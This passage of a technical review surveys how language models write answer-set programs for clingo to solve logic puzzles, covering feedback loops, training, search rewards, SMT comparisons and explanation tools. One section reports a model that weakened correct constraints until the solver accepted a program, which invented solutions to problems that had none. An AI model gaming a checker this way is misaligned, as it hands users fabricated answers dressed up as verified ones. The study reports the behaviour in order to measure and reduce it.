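With the solver's feedback, average accuracy rose from 49.8% to 88.5% on the 100 logic grid puzzles that Ishay and Lee took from the hardest part of an existing benchmark. On their own set, with grids of up to 12 × 12, it rose from 38.0% to 71.3%. Of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most. DeepSeek V3, the only one without special training to reason at length before answering, revised its programs more often than any other model but still ended up far behind.

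Revision did not always help. On questions about whether a conclusion holds in at least one answer set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.5% with its first programs to 93.8% with its final ones. It may have replaced some correct programs with wrong ones.

For the grid puzzles and Sudoku variants, Ishay and Lee sorted the failures of every model except DeepSeek V3 by type:

| Type of failure | First programs | Final programs |
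|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| No result within 80 seconds | 17 | 9 |
| No answer set | 116 | 104 |
| Answer set with a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

The loop removed nearly all the mistakes that make clingo print an error message. Slightly more programs than before ran normally but gave a wrong solution, probably because syntax errors had been hiding other mistakes, as Ishay and Lee suggest. These programs made up 19% of the failures before revision and 49% after. On the smaller grid puzzles, however, wrong solutions fell from 27 to 4. Almost all the remaining wrong solutions were for the Sudoku variants and the set with the largest grids, where checking an arrangement against every clue takes more work.

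Clingo can't check whether a program is a faithful translation of the problem, so the model that wrote the program alone decides whether to pass its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed solutions to 989 of the 1,000 problems, and 50 of them were wrong. DeepSeek V3 passed 667, and 249 of them were wrong. DeepSeek V3 made the most mistakes in writing programs and was also the worst at noticing them, so its approval is weak evidence that a program is right. These counts exclude problems on which a model never passed a solution.

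Giving the model a guide to ASP also improved the results. Ishay and Lee had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn the clingo manual into a guide of about 22,000 tokens, and also made a short 2,600-token version that covers only common constructs. On the grid puzzles, Sudoku variants and planning problems, the loop averaged 61.4% without a guide, 70.0% with the long one and 73.1% with the short one.

Ishay and Lee conclude that too much documentation distracts the models. The best evidence comes from the puzzles with the largest grids, where the models other than DeepSeek V3 left out a constraint in 46 programs without a guide, 66 with the long guide and 32 with the short one. Neither guide concerns the clues in a particular puzzle, so the length of the prompt is a plausible cause. But the short guide did better than the long one only on these puzzles and the planning problems. The two did about equally well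 on the smaller grid puzzles and the Sudoku variants.

### When there is no answer set

A wrong arrangement gives the model something to compare with the clues. An unsatisfiable program gives it much less. Suppose that a model translates clue 4 of "Against the Grain", that the $275 item is either the ash one or Yvette's, as two separate rules:

```
W="ash" :- match(E,P,W), P=275.
E="Yvette" :- match(E,P,W), P=275.
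```

Together, these rules require the item to be both ash and Yvette's. No candidate satisfies them along with the other clues, and clingo reports only that the program is unsatisfiable. Since the puzzle is supposed to have a solution, the model can infer that there is a mistake, but it could be in any of the rules.

Ishay and Lee suggested that future systems could show the model which rules conflict. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tried this with a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of rules that cannot all hold at once but can if any one of them is removed. The method finds this subset by taking out one constraint at a time and leaving it out if the remaining program still has no answer set.

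Applying this method to the faulty program in the order of the clues discards clues 1 and 2 and keeps the rule against repeats, clue 3 and both rules for clue 4. The conflict is now easy to find. According to clue 3, Tabitha's item costs $50 less than the sandalwood one, so one of the two must cost $275. But the first rule for clue 4 doesn't allow the sandalwood item to have that price, and the second doesn't allow Tabitha's item to have it.

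The subset still contains two correct rules, and only the puzzle's text can show which ones are wrong. There can also be more than one such subset. Going through the clues in reverse order would discard the rule about Yvette and keep clue 2, even though clue 2 is correct.

Sarkar tested the method on 77 problems, such as seating plans and duty rosters. Fourteen had no solution, so "unsatisfiable" was the right answer. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that there was no answer set, it invented a solution for 11 of the 14. In one case, it had to colour four points with three colours so that no two neighbours matched, which was impossible because every point neighboured every other. It weakened the rule about neighbours until clingo found an answer set. When the feedback included the conflicting constraints, the model invented a solution for only one problem.

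Part of this improvement may have come from an instruction to leave the program unchanged if the problem really had no solution, which only the message with the conflicting constraints included. The second model in the experiment, Gemma 4 31B, invented no solutions with either message. Its accuracy over all 77 problems was 88.3% with the plain message and 89.6% with the conflicting constraints, a difference of one problem.

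A logic grid puzzle does have a solution, but a model can make the same mistake by weakening a correct rule just to get an answer set. The weakened program would often have several answer sets, which clingo would reveal if it computed all of them.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) provides further evidence that the content of the feedback matters. In this study, a model answered questions about what a machine must do, and Z3, a solver from another family called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), checked the answers. After repeated attempts, the model reached 58.5% accuracy when it learned only that an answer had failed, 80.0% when it also saw which requirements the answer violated, and 98.5% when it saw a concrete situation in which the violation occurred. This setting is easier than a puzzle in one respect, because the checker already had formal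 requirements to compare the answers with. The only formal version of a puzzle's clues is the program that may be wrong.

### Testing parts of a program

A model can get more informative feedback by choosing what to run. In *ASP-Bench*, Szeider (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Python environment with clingo, a detailed guide to ASP and 128 problems, half easy and half hard, including logic grid puzzles. The model could run any number of tests within a time limit. Separate scripts, which the model never saw, then checked its solutions. The model solved all 128 problems in every run, with two runs for each easy problem and three for each hard one. On the hard problems, it ran code 7.7 times on average.

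In one run, the model worked on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The solver, clingo, could not finish the search for four disks in a reasonable time. The model then tried the same rules with one, two and three disks, and clingo solved these cases in less than 0.2 seconds. The model concluded that the rules were sound and the search was too large, so it tightened the program and solved the original problem. In Szeider's analysis, such tests of individual rules took up a larger share of the work on harder problems, except in the two longest runs, which relied more on repeated attempts at a full solution.

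The perfect score needs some qualification because Szeider had created the problems with the help of the same model and had refined the guide on a few of the easy ones. Szeider also didn't compare it with the same model working without feedback, so the result doesn't show how much the testing contributed.

Schrader and colleagues test partial programs systematically. Their models translate a puzzle one clue at a time, and clingo runs the unfinished program after each clue. If the puzzle's true solution disappears from the answer sets, the program so far must contain a mistake, because no later constraint can bring the solution back.

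Researchers preparing training data know each puzzle's solution, so they can check whether it is among the answer sets clingo returns. For a new puzzle, the solution is unknown, and the only evidence of whether the program is correct comes from clingo's error messages, if any, and the number of answer sets. Schrader and colleagues used clingo in both situations.

### Selecting programs for training

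Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of a particular task. In 2024, Coppolillo, Calimeri and colleagues, in *LLASP*, applied it to Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. They used templates to generate about 3.7 million requests with matching ASP code. One request was to prevent "car" number 11 from having the label "red", and the matching code was `:- assign(11,"red").`

In a small initial test, Gemma 2B wrote no valid code before fine-tuning. Afterwards, on 9,000 new requests, 97% of its programs ran and 89% had the right answer sets. But each request followed one of the templates and asked for a single pattern, such as one constraint or one choice, whereas a puzzle's clues vary in wording and in the patterns they combine. The model did badly when Coppolillo and colleagues added reworded requests to its training, and the results were mixed when they combined several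 patterns in one request.

Schrader and colleagues instead trained on whole puzzles, using the 50 training puzzles from Mitra and Baral's dataset. They needed only the puzzles and their solutions, because the models wrote the programs and clingo sorted them. For each step (the choice rule or one clue), a model wrote five alternatives, and clingo ran each one with the program so far. An alternative counted as "chosen" if the known solution was among the answer sets. It counted as "rejected" if the known solution was missing, there were no answer sets, or clingo printed an error or warning.

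The procedure then continued from up to two of the chosen alternatives. If all five were rejected, it skipped the clue and went on to the next. It could do this because the clues in these puzzles don't refer to one another. Schrader and colleagues kept only the steps with at least one chosen and one rejected alternative, to concentrate on difficult steps. This left 1,546 training examples from Llama-3.3 70B and 1,060 from Qwen3 32B.

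This filter catches rules that are too strict, but not rules that are too weak. If the rule for clue 3 of "Against the Grain" had the wrong sign, it would remove the true solution and be placed among the rejected alternatives. A rule that removed nothing would pass, because the true solution would remain. Schrader and colleagues acknowledge that even the chosen examples may contain mistakes.

They fine-tuned the models on the chosen examples alone. They also tried training on pairs of chosen and rejected examples, but this solved slightly fewer test puzzles, 51.4% instead of 55.4%. As a next step they suggested reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts receive a numerical reward and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Coppolillo and colleagues had already tried this without improving on ordinary fine-tuning.

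*Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) describes a version for optimization problems. The solver runs the finished program, and the model gets the correctness reward only if the result matches the known answer. This reward needs no partial programs, but it gives no credit for nine correct rules if the tenth is wrong.

### Choosing between rules without the solution

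On a new puzzle, the models again write several alternatives for each step, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Schrader and colleagues define the reward for a partial program Γ with M answer sets as

f(Γ, M) = 1/M − E(Γ) − U(Γ) − N(Γ)

The last three terms are penalties, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- E is 1 if clingo prints an error or a warning.
- U is 1 if the program runs but has no answer set. The fraction 1/M has no value in this case and has to count as 0.
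- N is 1 if the number of answer sets exceeds a fixed limit, which protects the computer from running out of memory.

The fraction favours programs with fewer answer sets, because each clue should narrow down the possibilities or at least not add any. For the step with the choice rule, the correct number of answer sets is known in advance, so a strict check for (n!)^(m−1) answer sets replaces the fraction.

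For the correct program for "Against the Grain", which Ishay and colleagues supplied, the numbers are:

| Program so far | Answer sets | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rule and rule against repeats | 36 | passes the check |
| with clue 1 | 12 | 1/12 |
| with clue 2 | 6 | 1/6 |
| with clue 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| with clue 4 | 1 | 1 |

The reward can also prefer a wrong rule to a correct one. Clue 2 says that the poplar item costs more than Yvette's. Suppose that one alternative for this clue has the comparison the right way round, `P>Q`, and another has it reversed, `P<Q`. The correct rule leaves 6 answer sets and earns 1/6, but the reversed rule leaves only 2 and earns 1/2, so the search keeps the reversed one. Correct rules for clues 3 and 4 then lead to a single answer set and the full reward of 1:

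- Bonita $325 ash, Yvette $275 sandalwood, Tabitha $225 poplar

The poplar item is now cheaper than Yvette's. The reversed rule would have failed in the selection of training data, because its two answer sets do not include the true solution. Without the solution, the reward does not reveal the error. The wrong sign in clue 3 is just as hard to detect, since it produces the same counts as the correct rule.

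If every alternative for a step has a negative reward, the model writes twice as many new ones. The search can also go back to an earlier clue, try another alternative there and redo all the clues that follow. These measures help with errors and contradictions, but the reversed rule would not trigger them because its reward is positive.

### How much training and search helped

Schrader and colleagues tested four open-weight models on the 74 test puzzles without duplicates, using the simpler prompt with two examples. With search, the models wrote five alternatives for each step, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the final program had exactly one answer set, the correct one.

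| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 31.1% | 55.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.6% | 23.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0% | 21.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 24.3% | 43.2% |

The two 8B models wrote too little usable ASP to produce their own training data, so they learned from Llama-3.3 70B's examples and an equal number from Coppolillo and colleagues' dataset. On GridPuzzles, the dataset with larger grids, accuracy was lower but followed the same pattern. Llama-3.3 70B rose from 8.0% to 16.8% with fine-tuning and to 23.7% with search, and Qwen3 32B rose from 18.2% to 21.9% with fine-tuning and to 33.9% with search.

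Search also improved OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini without fine-tuning or the two measures for negative rewards, raising its score on the 74 puzzles from 39.2% to 55.4%. The reward evidently helps more often than it misleads. One likely reason is that many of the untrained Llama's programs contained errors or had no answer set, which are the faults clingo can recognize without knowing the solution.

The fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B gained 11.4 points from search. Choosing the best of five alternatives accounted for 7.3 of them, and the measures for negative rewards added the rest. Using 25 alternatives instead of five raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.2% but took roughly five times as much generated text. With ten alternatives, accuracy was 65.1%. One puzzle out of 74 is worth 1.4 points, so the differences between five, ten and 25 alternatives may be due to chance.

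Llama-3.3 70B scored highest with the six prompts of the 2023 pipeline. With those prompts, fine-tuning raised its score from 56.8% to 78.4% on the 74 puzzles and from 33.9% to 55.5% on GridPuzzles, even though the fine-tuning used a different prompt. Schrader and colleagues could not add their search to the pipeline because its last step writes the rules for all the clues at once, which leaves no partial programs for clingo to test.

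## When is a solver worth using, and why answer-set programming?

In 2023, GPT-4 solved most of the test puzzles with the six-step pipeline but few of them alone, so a solver was clearly worth using. Models trained since then to reason at length before answering can solve many puzzles that GPT-4 could not. With a solver, one mistranslated clue can also spoil an answer that the model might have found alone. Whether a solver helps now depends mostly on how large the puzzle is and how hard its text is to translate.

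### The effect of puzzle size

Ishay and Lee gave five models the same problems with and without ASP. They took 100 hard grid puzzles from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 computer-generated puzzles about people in a row of houses. Its largest grids have six houses and six characteristics, such as nationality and occupation. Ishay and Lee's own set has 20 puzzles in each of five sizes, from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. They also used Sudoku variants with unusual extra rules.

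| Model | ZebraLogic, alone | with ASP | Up to 12 × 12, alone | with ASP | Sudoku variants, alone | with ASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 96.7% | 32.3% | 97.7% | 10.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.0% | 84.3% | 20.0% | 70.3% | 7.3% | 65.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.7% | 95.0% | 34.0% | 76.7% | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.0% | 97.3% | 27.7% | 75.0% | 8.3% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 42.0% | 69.0% | 7.0% | 37.0% | 1.0% | 21.7% |

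On the ZebraLogic puzzles, the models that did best alone gained the least from ASP. o4-mini improved by 6 points there, but by 43 points on the set with larger grids. ASP helped most on the 12 × 12 grids, where Gemini 2.5 Pro solved no puzzles alone and all of them with ASP. It wrote about 25,000 tokens per puzzle either way.

A 6 × 6 puzzle of this type has about 10^17 possible arrangements before any clue applies, and a 12 × 12 puzzle has about 10^104. A model working alone has to search these arrangements in text. With ASP, it writes only a few lines for each category and a rule or two for each clue, so the program's length grows roughly in proportion to the puzzle's, and the solver, clingo, does the search. The models' output reflected this difference. They wrote more as the grids grew when using ASP, but when working alone they wrote more only up to 8 × 8 and then less on the larger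 grids, where their accuracy collapsed.

Writing programs and solving puzzles also seem to be partly separate skills. Without ASP, o4-mini averaged 63.4% over all the benchmarks, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 43.3%, but with ASP it was behind, 82.3% to 86.9%. On the planning problems, o4-mini scored lower with ASP (72.7%) than without it (81.0%).

### Newer models without a solver

All five of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and unaided scores on ZebraLogic have risen since. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) gives 91.7% as the best score on the official leaderboard in June 2026. That score belonged to o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, so the leaderboard was probably out of date. The top three models in a separate ranking, LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic*, are all open-weight: Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B (97.3%), Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking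 (95.5%) and another version of Qwen3 235B (95.0%). The leading proprietary models of late 2026 are stronger in general and would probably solve nearly all of ZebraLogic.

For grids of up to 6 × 6, accuracy is therefore no longer much of a reason to give a leading model a solver, but it still is for a small model. Skaisgiris and colleagues used a solver for exact cover problems, which involve picking options from a list that together cover every item exactly once. The model builds the problem for the solver by calling ready-made functions, one for each type of clue, rather than writing a program freely. With this method, the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2 solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic puzzles, about as many as the best open-weight models, which have roughly ten times the parameters, solve alone.

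They also made 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten characteristics. These are the results for a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, by the number of possible arrangements:

| Possible arrangements | Alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 10^3 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 10^3 to 10^6 | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| 10^6 to 10^10 | 55.0% | 92.5% |
| 10^10 to 10^18 | 6.5% | 88.5% |
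| 10^18 to 10^30 | 0.8% | 52.1% |
| 10^30 to 10^50 | 0% | 38.8% |

On the smallest puzzles, the model did slightly better without the solver. The steep decline after that is partly due to its output limit, which was 4,096 tokens for ZebraLogic and about 30,000 for the larger puzzles. On its own, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached the higher limit on every one of the larger puzzles before answering, but it solved 84.8% of them with the solver. With more tokens, a model would solve more puzzles alone, but it would cost more to run.

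Other types of grid puzzle were still hard for the leading models in early 2026. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 pencil puzzles, a family of logic puzzles that includes Sudoku. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning effort, solved 20.2% in a single attempt and 56.0% when it could use a checker to test its intermediate positions against the rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.3% to 30.0% with the same help. The checker only pointed out broken rules, so the model still had to search for the solution, and attempts took a median of 17 minutes. Newer models may need less help, but these results suggest that even strong models benefit from an exact outside check when a puzzle is hard enough.

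### When writing a program did worse

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, reached a much less favourable verdict on writing programs. They compared writing a program with solving directly for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on 100 problems of each of four types: ZebraLogic puzzles, scheduling a meeting in shared calendars, planning a trip through several cities, and arranging to meet friends around a city. Writing a program did worse in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type.

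Programs also failed more often as the problems grew. Amonkar and colleagues sorted the problems by their number of constraints and looked at the models' Python programs. In 10 of 12 combinations, accuracy on the fifth with the most constraints was less than half of that on the fifth with the fewest. (They left out calendar scheduling, which was too easy.)

Several differences help explain why Ishay and Lee found the opposite. Three of the four problem types were not grid puzzles, and on ZebraLogic most of the models already did well alone, which left little for a solver to improve. The models also wrote Python instead of ASP and had no guide to the language. They either used ordinary Python, in which they had to program the search as well as the constraints, or wrote Python code that calls the SMT solver Z3.

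The feedback may matter most. Amonkar and colleagues allowed up to five revisions, but only when the program gave an error or found no plan. A wrong plan counted as the final answer. In Ishay and Lee's loop, the model receives the solution and can reject it. Wrong plans were the most persistent failure in the two problem types that Amonkar and colleagues analysed in detail. They examined 80 faulty programs by hand, and in 95% of the 40 from Qwen3 32B, the cause was a constraint that the model had translated wrongly. One program, for example, had a meeting window of 9:00 to 16:00 instead of 9:00 to 18:00.

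Because of mistakes like this, a solver cannot remove the effect of puzzle size altogether. If a model translates each clue correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will translate all the clues correctly in 82% of puzzles with 10 clues, but in only 60% of puzzles with 25. This decline is much slower than the growth in the number of arrangements, and revision can offset some of it. But for a problem with many conditions and few possible answers, it may well be safer for the model to solve it directly.

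Most of the reasoning models used fewer reasoning tokens to write a program than to solve the puzzle directly, although Qwen3 did not on ZebraLogic. The difference would have been larger if the models had not sometimes solved the puzzle before writing the program.

### Can a model do the solver's work?

A model that can write an answer-set program might also be able to work out the answer set itself, which would make clingo unnecessary. In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 14 models, including DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini. Their benchmark, ASPBench (unrelated to Szeider's ASP-Bench), gives the model a finished program and one of three tasks.

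The easiest task was to decide whether a given fact is true, false or unknown in a program with a single answer set. The best models scored about 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that weights the three possible answers equally. The second task was to judge whether a proposed set of facts is an answer set, and the best score was 0.87. On average, the models rejected 41% of the correct answer sets and accepted 39% of the sets that were missing one fact.

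The third task was to compute an answer set, which is what clingo does. On average, the models succeeded on 23.2% of the artificial programs and 8.6% of the programs for well-known problems, such as Sudoku, the eight queens and the zebra puzzle. The best model on these well-known problems, o3-mini, reached 26.4%.

These well-known problems had no more rules than the artificial ones, but Ren and colleagues point out that their logic was more complex. In particular, only the programs for these problems contained constraints, which make up most of the program for a logic grid puzzle. A solver can often reach an answer set by applying rules one after another if there are no constraints, but otherwise it has to try a candidate, find the conflict and back up, possibly many times.

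The models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But clingo took only 2.3 seconds per run on average in Ishay and Lee's experiments, and its result follows exactly from the program. A model that imitates the solver can introduce errors beyond those already made in the translation.

### ASP and SMT

Ishay and Lee repeated their experiment with SMT as an alternative to ASP, using the Z3 solver and the same self-correction loop. This comparison included no guide for either language. The last column shows the earlier results for ASP with the short guide.

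| Type of problem | SMT, no guide | ASP, no guide | ASP, short guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ZebraLogic puzzles | 84.0% | 75.2% | 88.5% |
| Grids up to 12 × 12 | 72.2% | 56.2% | 71.3% |
| Sudoku variants | 60.0% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Planning | 60.6% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
| Defaults: does it hold in every answer set? | 35.8% | 92.9% | 90.5% |
| Defaults: does it hold in at least one? | 35.0% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
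| Conflicting rules with priorities | 60.1% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

SMT did better than ASP on both sets of grid puzzles. Ishay and Lee attribute this mainly to training data, since programmers use Z3 widely through Python and models have probably seen far more code for it. The guide closed the gap, but the models had no comparable guide to Z3, so the last column is not a fair comparison of the languages.

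Much of the gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 25% of the larger grids with ASP and 88% with SMT. Without this model, the averages are 64.0% for ASP and 68.3% for SMT, and ASP is ahead on the ZebraLogic puzzles, 84.5% to 80.8%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash often used clingo's operators wrongly. One mistake that Ishay and Lee mention is the use of `abs` for absolute values, which clingo writes with vertical bars. Suppose that the person who likes satire lives next to the person who likes fairy tales. The first constraint below is correct and the second is not:

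```
:- likes(H,satire), likes(J,fairy_tale), |H-J|!=1.
:- likes(H,satire), likes(J,fairy_tale), abs(H-J)!=1.
```

Clingo treats `abs(1)` as a name, like `satire`, and a name never equals the number 1. The second constraint therefore removes every candidate, so the program has no answer set. This type of mistake probably explains many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures. After revision, 61 of its 62 failed programs for the ZebraLogic puzzles had no answer set. On the larger grids, its operator mistakes fell from 36 without a guide to 2 with the short guide.

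The results for defaults and exceptions have a deeper cause. A default is a rule that holds unless something speaks against it. "Birds fly, but penguins don't" is the standard example:

```
bird("Tweety"; "Pingu").
penguin("Pingu").
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

The program has one answer set, in which Tweety flies and Pingu doesn't. The rule applies to Tweety because nothing in the program implies that Tweety is a penguin. If we add the fact `penguin("Tweety").`, we can no longer conclude that Tweety flies. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because adding information can remove a conclusion.

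Z3 works with ordinary logic, in which adding information never removes a conclusion. The closest translation of the rule is this:

```
ForAll(x, Implies(And(bird(x), Not(penguin(x))), flies(x)))
```

It means that every bird that is not a penguin flies. The facts don't settle whether Tweety is a penguin, and ordinary logic leaves such questions open. Tweety may be a penguin that cannot fly, so it doesn't follow that Tweety flies. It doesn't follow that Tweety cannot fly either, so the answer is "unknown".

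With SMT, the models answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the questions about whether a conclusion holds in every answer set, although this was correct for only about a third of the questions. Their accuracy was 35.8%, close to chance and well below the 59.0% they achieved without a solver.

Z3 can produce the intended result if we add a statement that Pingu is the only penguin. But then adding a second penguin means changing that statement as well as adding a new fact. When many rules and exceptions depend on one another, someone has to work out such statements for all of them, whereas ASP builds them into its definition of an answer set.

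That definition also helps with puzzles in which things have to be connected. Ishay and Lee's short guide includes the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network once. With `cycle(X,Y)` for a step from X to Y, these rules make sure that the trip is a single loop:

```
reached(1).
reached(Y) :- reached(X), cycle(X,Y).
:- node(Y), not reached(Y).
```

If the trip consisted of two separate loops, ordinary logic would allow the points in the second loop to count as reached, because each would follow from the one before it. An answer set cannot contain facts that support only one another, so in ASP those points do not count as reached. The same technique works for Hitori, where the white cells must form one connected area. An SMT program would need an addition, such as numbering each cell by its distance from a starting point.

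### Python and first-order logic

Other researchers have the model write Python or first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Python is familiar, and in Amonkar and colleagues' experiments it did better than code for Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, even though the models had to write the search themselves. A reader then has to check the search for mistakes as well as the constraints. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, had models write first-order logic, which they say models produce more reliably than ASP. Conventional code then converted it for Z3, the logic programming language Prolog or a Python constraint library. On 300 small puzzles, four leading models of 2025 scored at least 99.7% with chain of thought and lost between 0.3 and 1 point with a solver. The solver made little difference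 on deductions of up to 5 steps, but at 14 to 17 steps models scored 14 points higher with it, even though they had only one attempt at the translation.

### The case for ASP in grid puzzles

Ordinary logic grid puzzles don't involve defaults. Each puzzle lists all the items, and each clue is a plain condition on how they match. The strongest argument for ASP over SMT therefore doesn't apply to them. The remaining arguments are that ASP programs are short, clingo can count solutions, and tools exist for explaining the results.

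The first of these is mainly an advantage over Python with a handwritten search. A program for Z3 can be just as short. For "Against the Grain", we can give each employee and each wood a variable for its price. We then require all six prices to be 225, 275 or 325, with no repeats among the employees or among the woods. The four clues become:

```
bonita == 325
poplar > yvette
tabitha == sandalwood - 50
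Xor(ash == 275, yvette == 275)
```

`Xor` requires exactly one of the two statements to be true. These lines are at least as easy to compare with the clues as the ASP rules are, so ASP has no readability advantage here.

Clingo and Z3 differ more in how they count solutions. Clingo can list all the answer sets in one run. Z3 returns one solution, and to look for another, the user has to add a constraint that excludes the first and run the solver again. One extra run is enough to check whether a solution is unique, so ASP has only a small advantage there. The advantage is greater for methods that need the number of solutions, such as Schrader and colleagues' reward, which compares how many answer sets remain after each clue. Even clingo cannot list all the answer sets for large grids, where the first few clues may leave billions.

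Counting solutions is not unique to ASP either. Skaisgiris and colleagues' solver can also list all solutions, and their method uses this to tell the model whether its translation is too weak (several solutions) or too strict (none). Together with a check for missing clues, this feedback raised gpt-oss-20b's score on ZebraLogic from 69.4% to 84.7%.

Explanation tools depend more closely on ASP itself. Every fact in an answer set needs a supporting rule, so a tool can trace any fact back through these rules to the facts and choices behind it. A Z3 solution is only an assignment of values that satisfies the constraints, with no such links between values.

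## What does the solver's output show, and how can it be explained?

Solving a puzzle with ASP can produce three records. The program contains the rules, and the answer set lists the facts that hold in a solution. A justification is a structured explanation of why a particular fact is in the answer set, and building one requires a separate tool.

The program for "Against the Grain" and its answer set each take a minute to read, but neither contains any reasoning steps. The answer set includes the fact that Yvette's item costs $275, but a reader has to work out why from the rules. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) points out that answer sets alone usually contain little that would explain a result.

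The solver's search steps make a poor explanation of its answer. Arias, Carro and colleagues note in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020) that most ASP systems search through ground rules in a way that doesn't match how people think about reasoning. Many of the combinations that clasp, clingo's search program, rules out have no bearing on the final answer, and different settings can produce a different search with the same result.

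### Zero, one or many answer sets

Before asking why a fact holds, an auditor can learn something from the number of answer sets.

If the solver finds no answer sets, the program's rules contradict one another. A published puzzle should have a solution, so the program or, less often, the puzzle contains a mistake.

If the program has exactly one answer set, the rules determine every pairing. This is the expected result for a logic grid puzzle, but it does not show whether the rules match the puzzle's text.

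If there are several answer sets, the rules leave something open, and the first that clingo prints is only one of the possibilities. Comparing the answer sets helps locate the gap. Without clue 4, for example, "Against the Grain" has two solutions, which have in common only that Bonita's item costs $325 and the ash item costs $225. Eiter and colleagues describe a tool called fasp for programs with too many answer sets to compare by eye. It finds the facts that occur in only some answer sets, and the user can require or forbid any of them to see which possibilities remain. However, several answer sets can contain the same solution and differ only in helper facts.

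These readings depend on a completed search. If clingo stops at the first answer set or runs out of time, the number is unknown.

### Tracing a fact back to its rules

Eiter and colleagues sort explanation methods by the question a user might ask. The two questions that matter most here are why a fact is in a given answer set and why it is in every answer set. When a puzzle has a single solution, both questions apply to the same facts, but the explanations can be very different. Most available tools answer the first question.

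One of them is xclingo, the system that Cabalar and colleagues built. The programmer attaches a readable message to a rule, in a comment that clingo ignores:

```
%!trace_rule {"Relay damaged at time %",T}
damaged(relay,T) :- surge(T).
```

This rule, shown in simplified form, comes from a program that diagnoses why a light bulb in a circuit stays off. When the rule applies, xclingo replaces the second percent sign in the comment with the value of `T`, the time, and puts the message into a tree, where each message has its reasons below it. In one answer set, the relay is not working because it was damaged, and it was damaged because of a power surge.

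xclingo's explanation trees leave out every use of default negation. Otherwise, an explanation of why a light is still off after 20 time steps would have to list every action that could have turned it on but didn't happen. The omission also means that xclingo cannot explain why a fact is missing.

s(CASP), the system that Arias and colleagues use, can explain its answers. It works backwards from a question, looking for rules that would establish the answer, and doesn't ground the program first. For each statement, it also constructs rules for when the statement does not hold. In one example, a program for treating poor eyesight recommends an artificial lens inside the eye for a patient named Peter. The explanation includes the reasons for rejecting other options. Peter can't afford laser surgery, finds glasses impractical because he plays sports, and can't use contact lenses because he is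 afraid to touch his eyes. s(CASP) can print such explanations as English text, using a general pattern or one that the programmer supplies.

In *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*, Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023) present xASP2, which draws a graph of why a fact is present or absent and handles more of clingo's language. They tried it on a commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts that should have had one answer set but had two. For one unexpected fact, xASP2 took about 15 seconds to produce a graph that involved only 30 of the rules and 11 of the facts. The graph doesn't identify the mistake, but someone looking for it has far less to read.

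| Tool | Explains missing facts | Accepts choice rules | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| xclingo | no | yes | tree of messages |
| s(CASP) | yes | no | tree, also as English text |
| xASP2 | yes | yes | graph |
| UCOREXPLAIN | yes | yes | graph |

The last tool, UCOREXPLAIN, takes a different approach, which is easier to appreciate after seeing what the other three do with a puzzle.

### "It was chosen"

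Tracing a fact to its rules works well for the circuit and the eye patient because the rules in those programs derive conclusions. In a logic grid puzzle, the clues are constraints, which derive nothing, so every `match` fact traces back to the choice rule.

A tool like xclingo can therefore explain why Yvette made the $275 sandalwood item only by stating that Yvette is an employee, $275 is a price and sandalwood is a wood. These reasons are correct, but they would support any of the nine items Yvette could have made. The trees for the circuit end in the same way. The message about the power surge begins with "Hypothesis" because the program assumed the surge to account for the observations.

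s(CASP) doesn't accept choice rules, so the programmer has to replace each of them with a pair of rules that use default negation. The explanation then goes in a circle. Eiter and colleagues give an example about an old donkey that its owner will either sell or keep as a musician. According to s(CASP), the donkey is sold because there is no evidence that it is a musician, and there is no such evidence because "it is assumed that 'sold' holds".

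This can happen even when the rules leave no real choice. Alviano and colleagues use a small network with connections between a and b, a and d, and d and c. The program chooses a direction for each connection, and a constraint requires that both a and b can reach c. The only solution is the path from b through a and d to c. But xASP2 justifies the direction from b to a only by the fact that the connection exists. Its explanation omits the constraint, which is the reason the connection can't run the other way.

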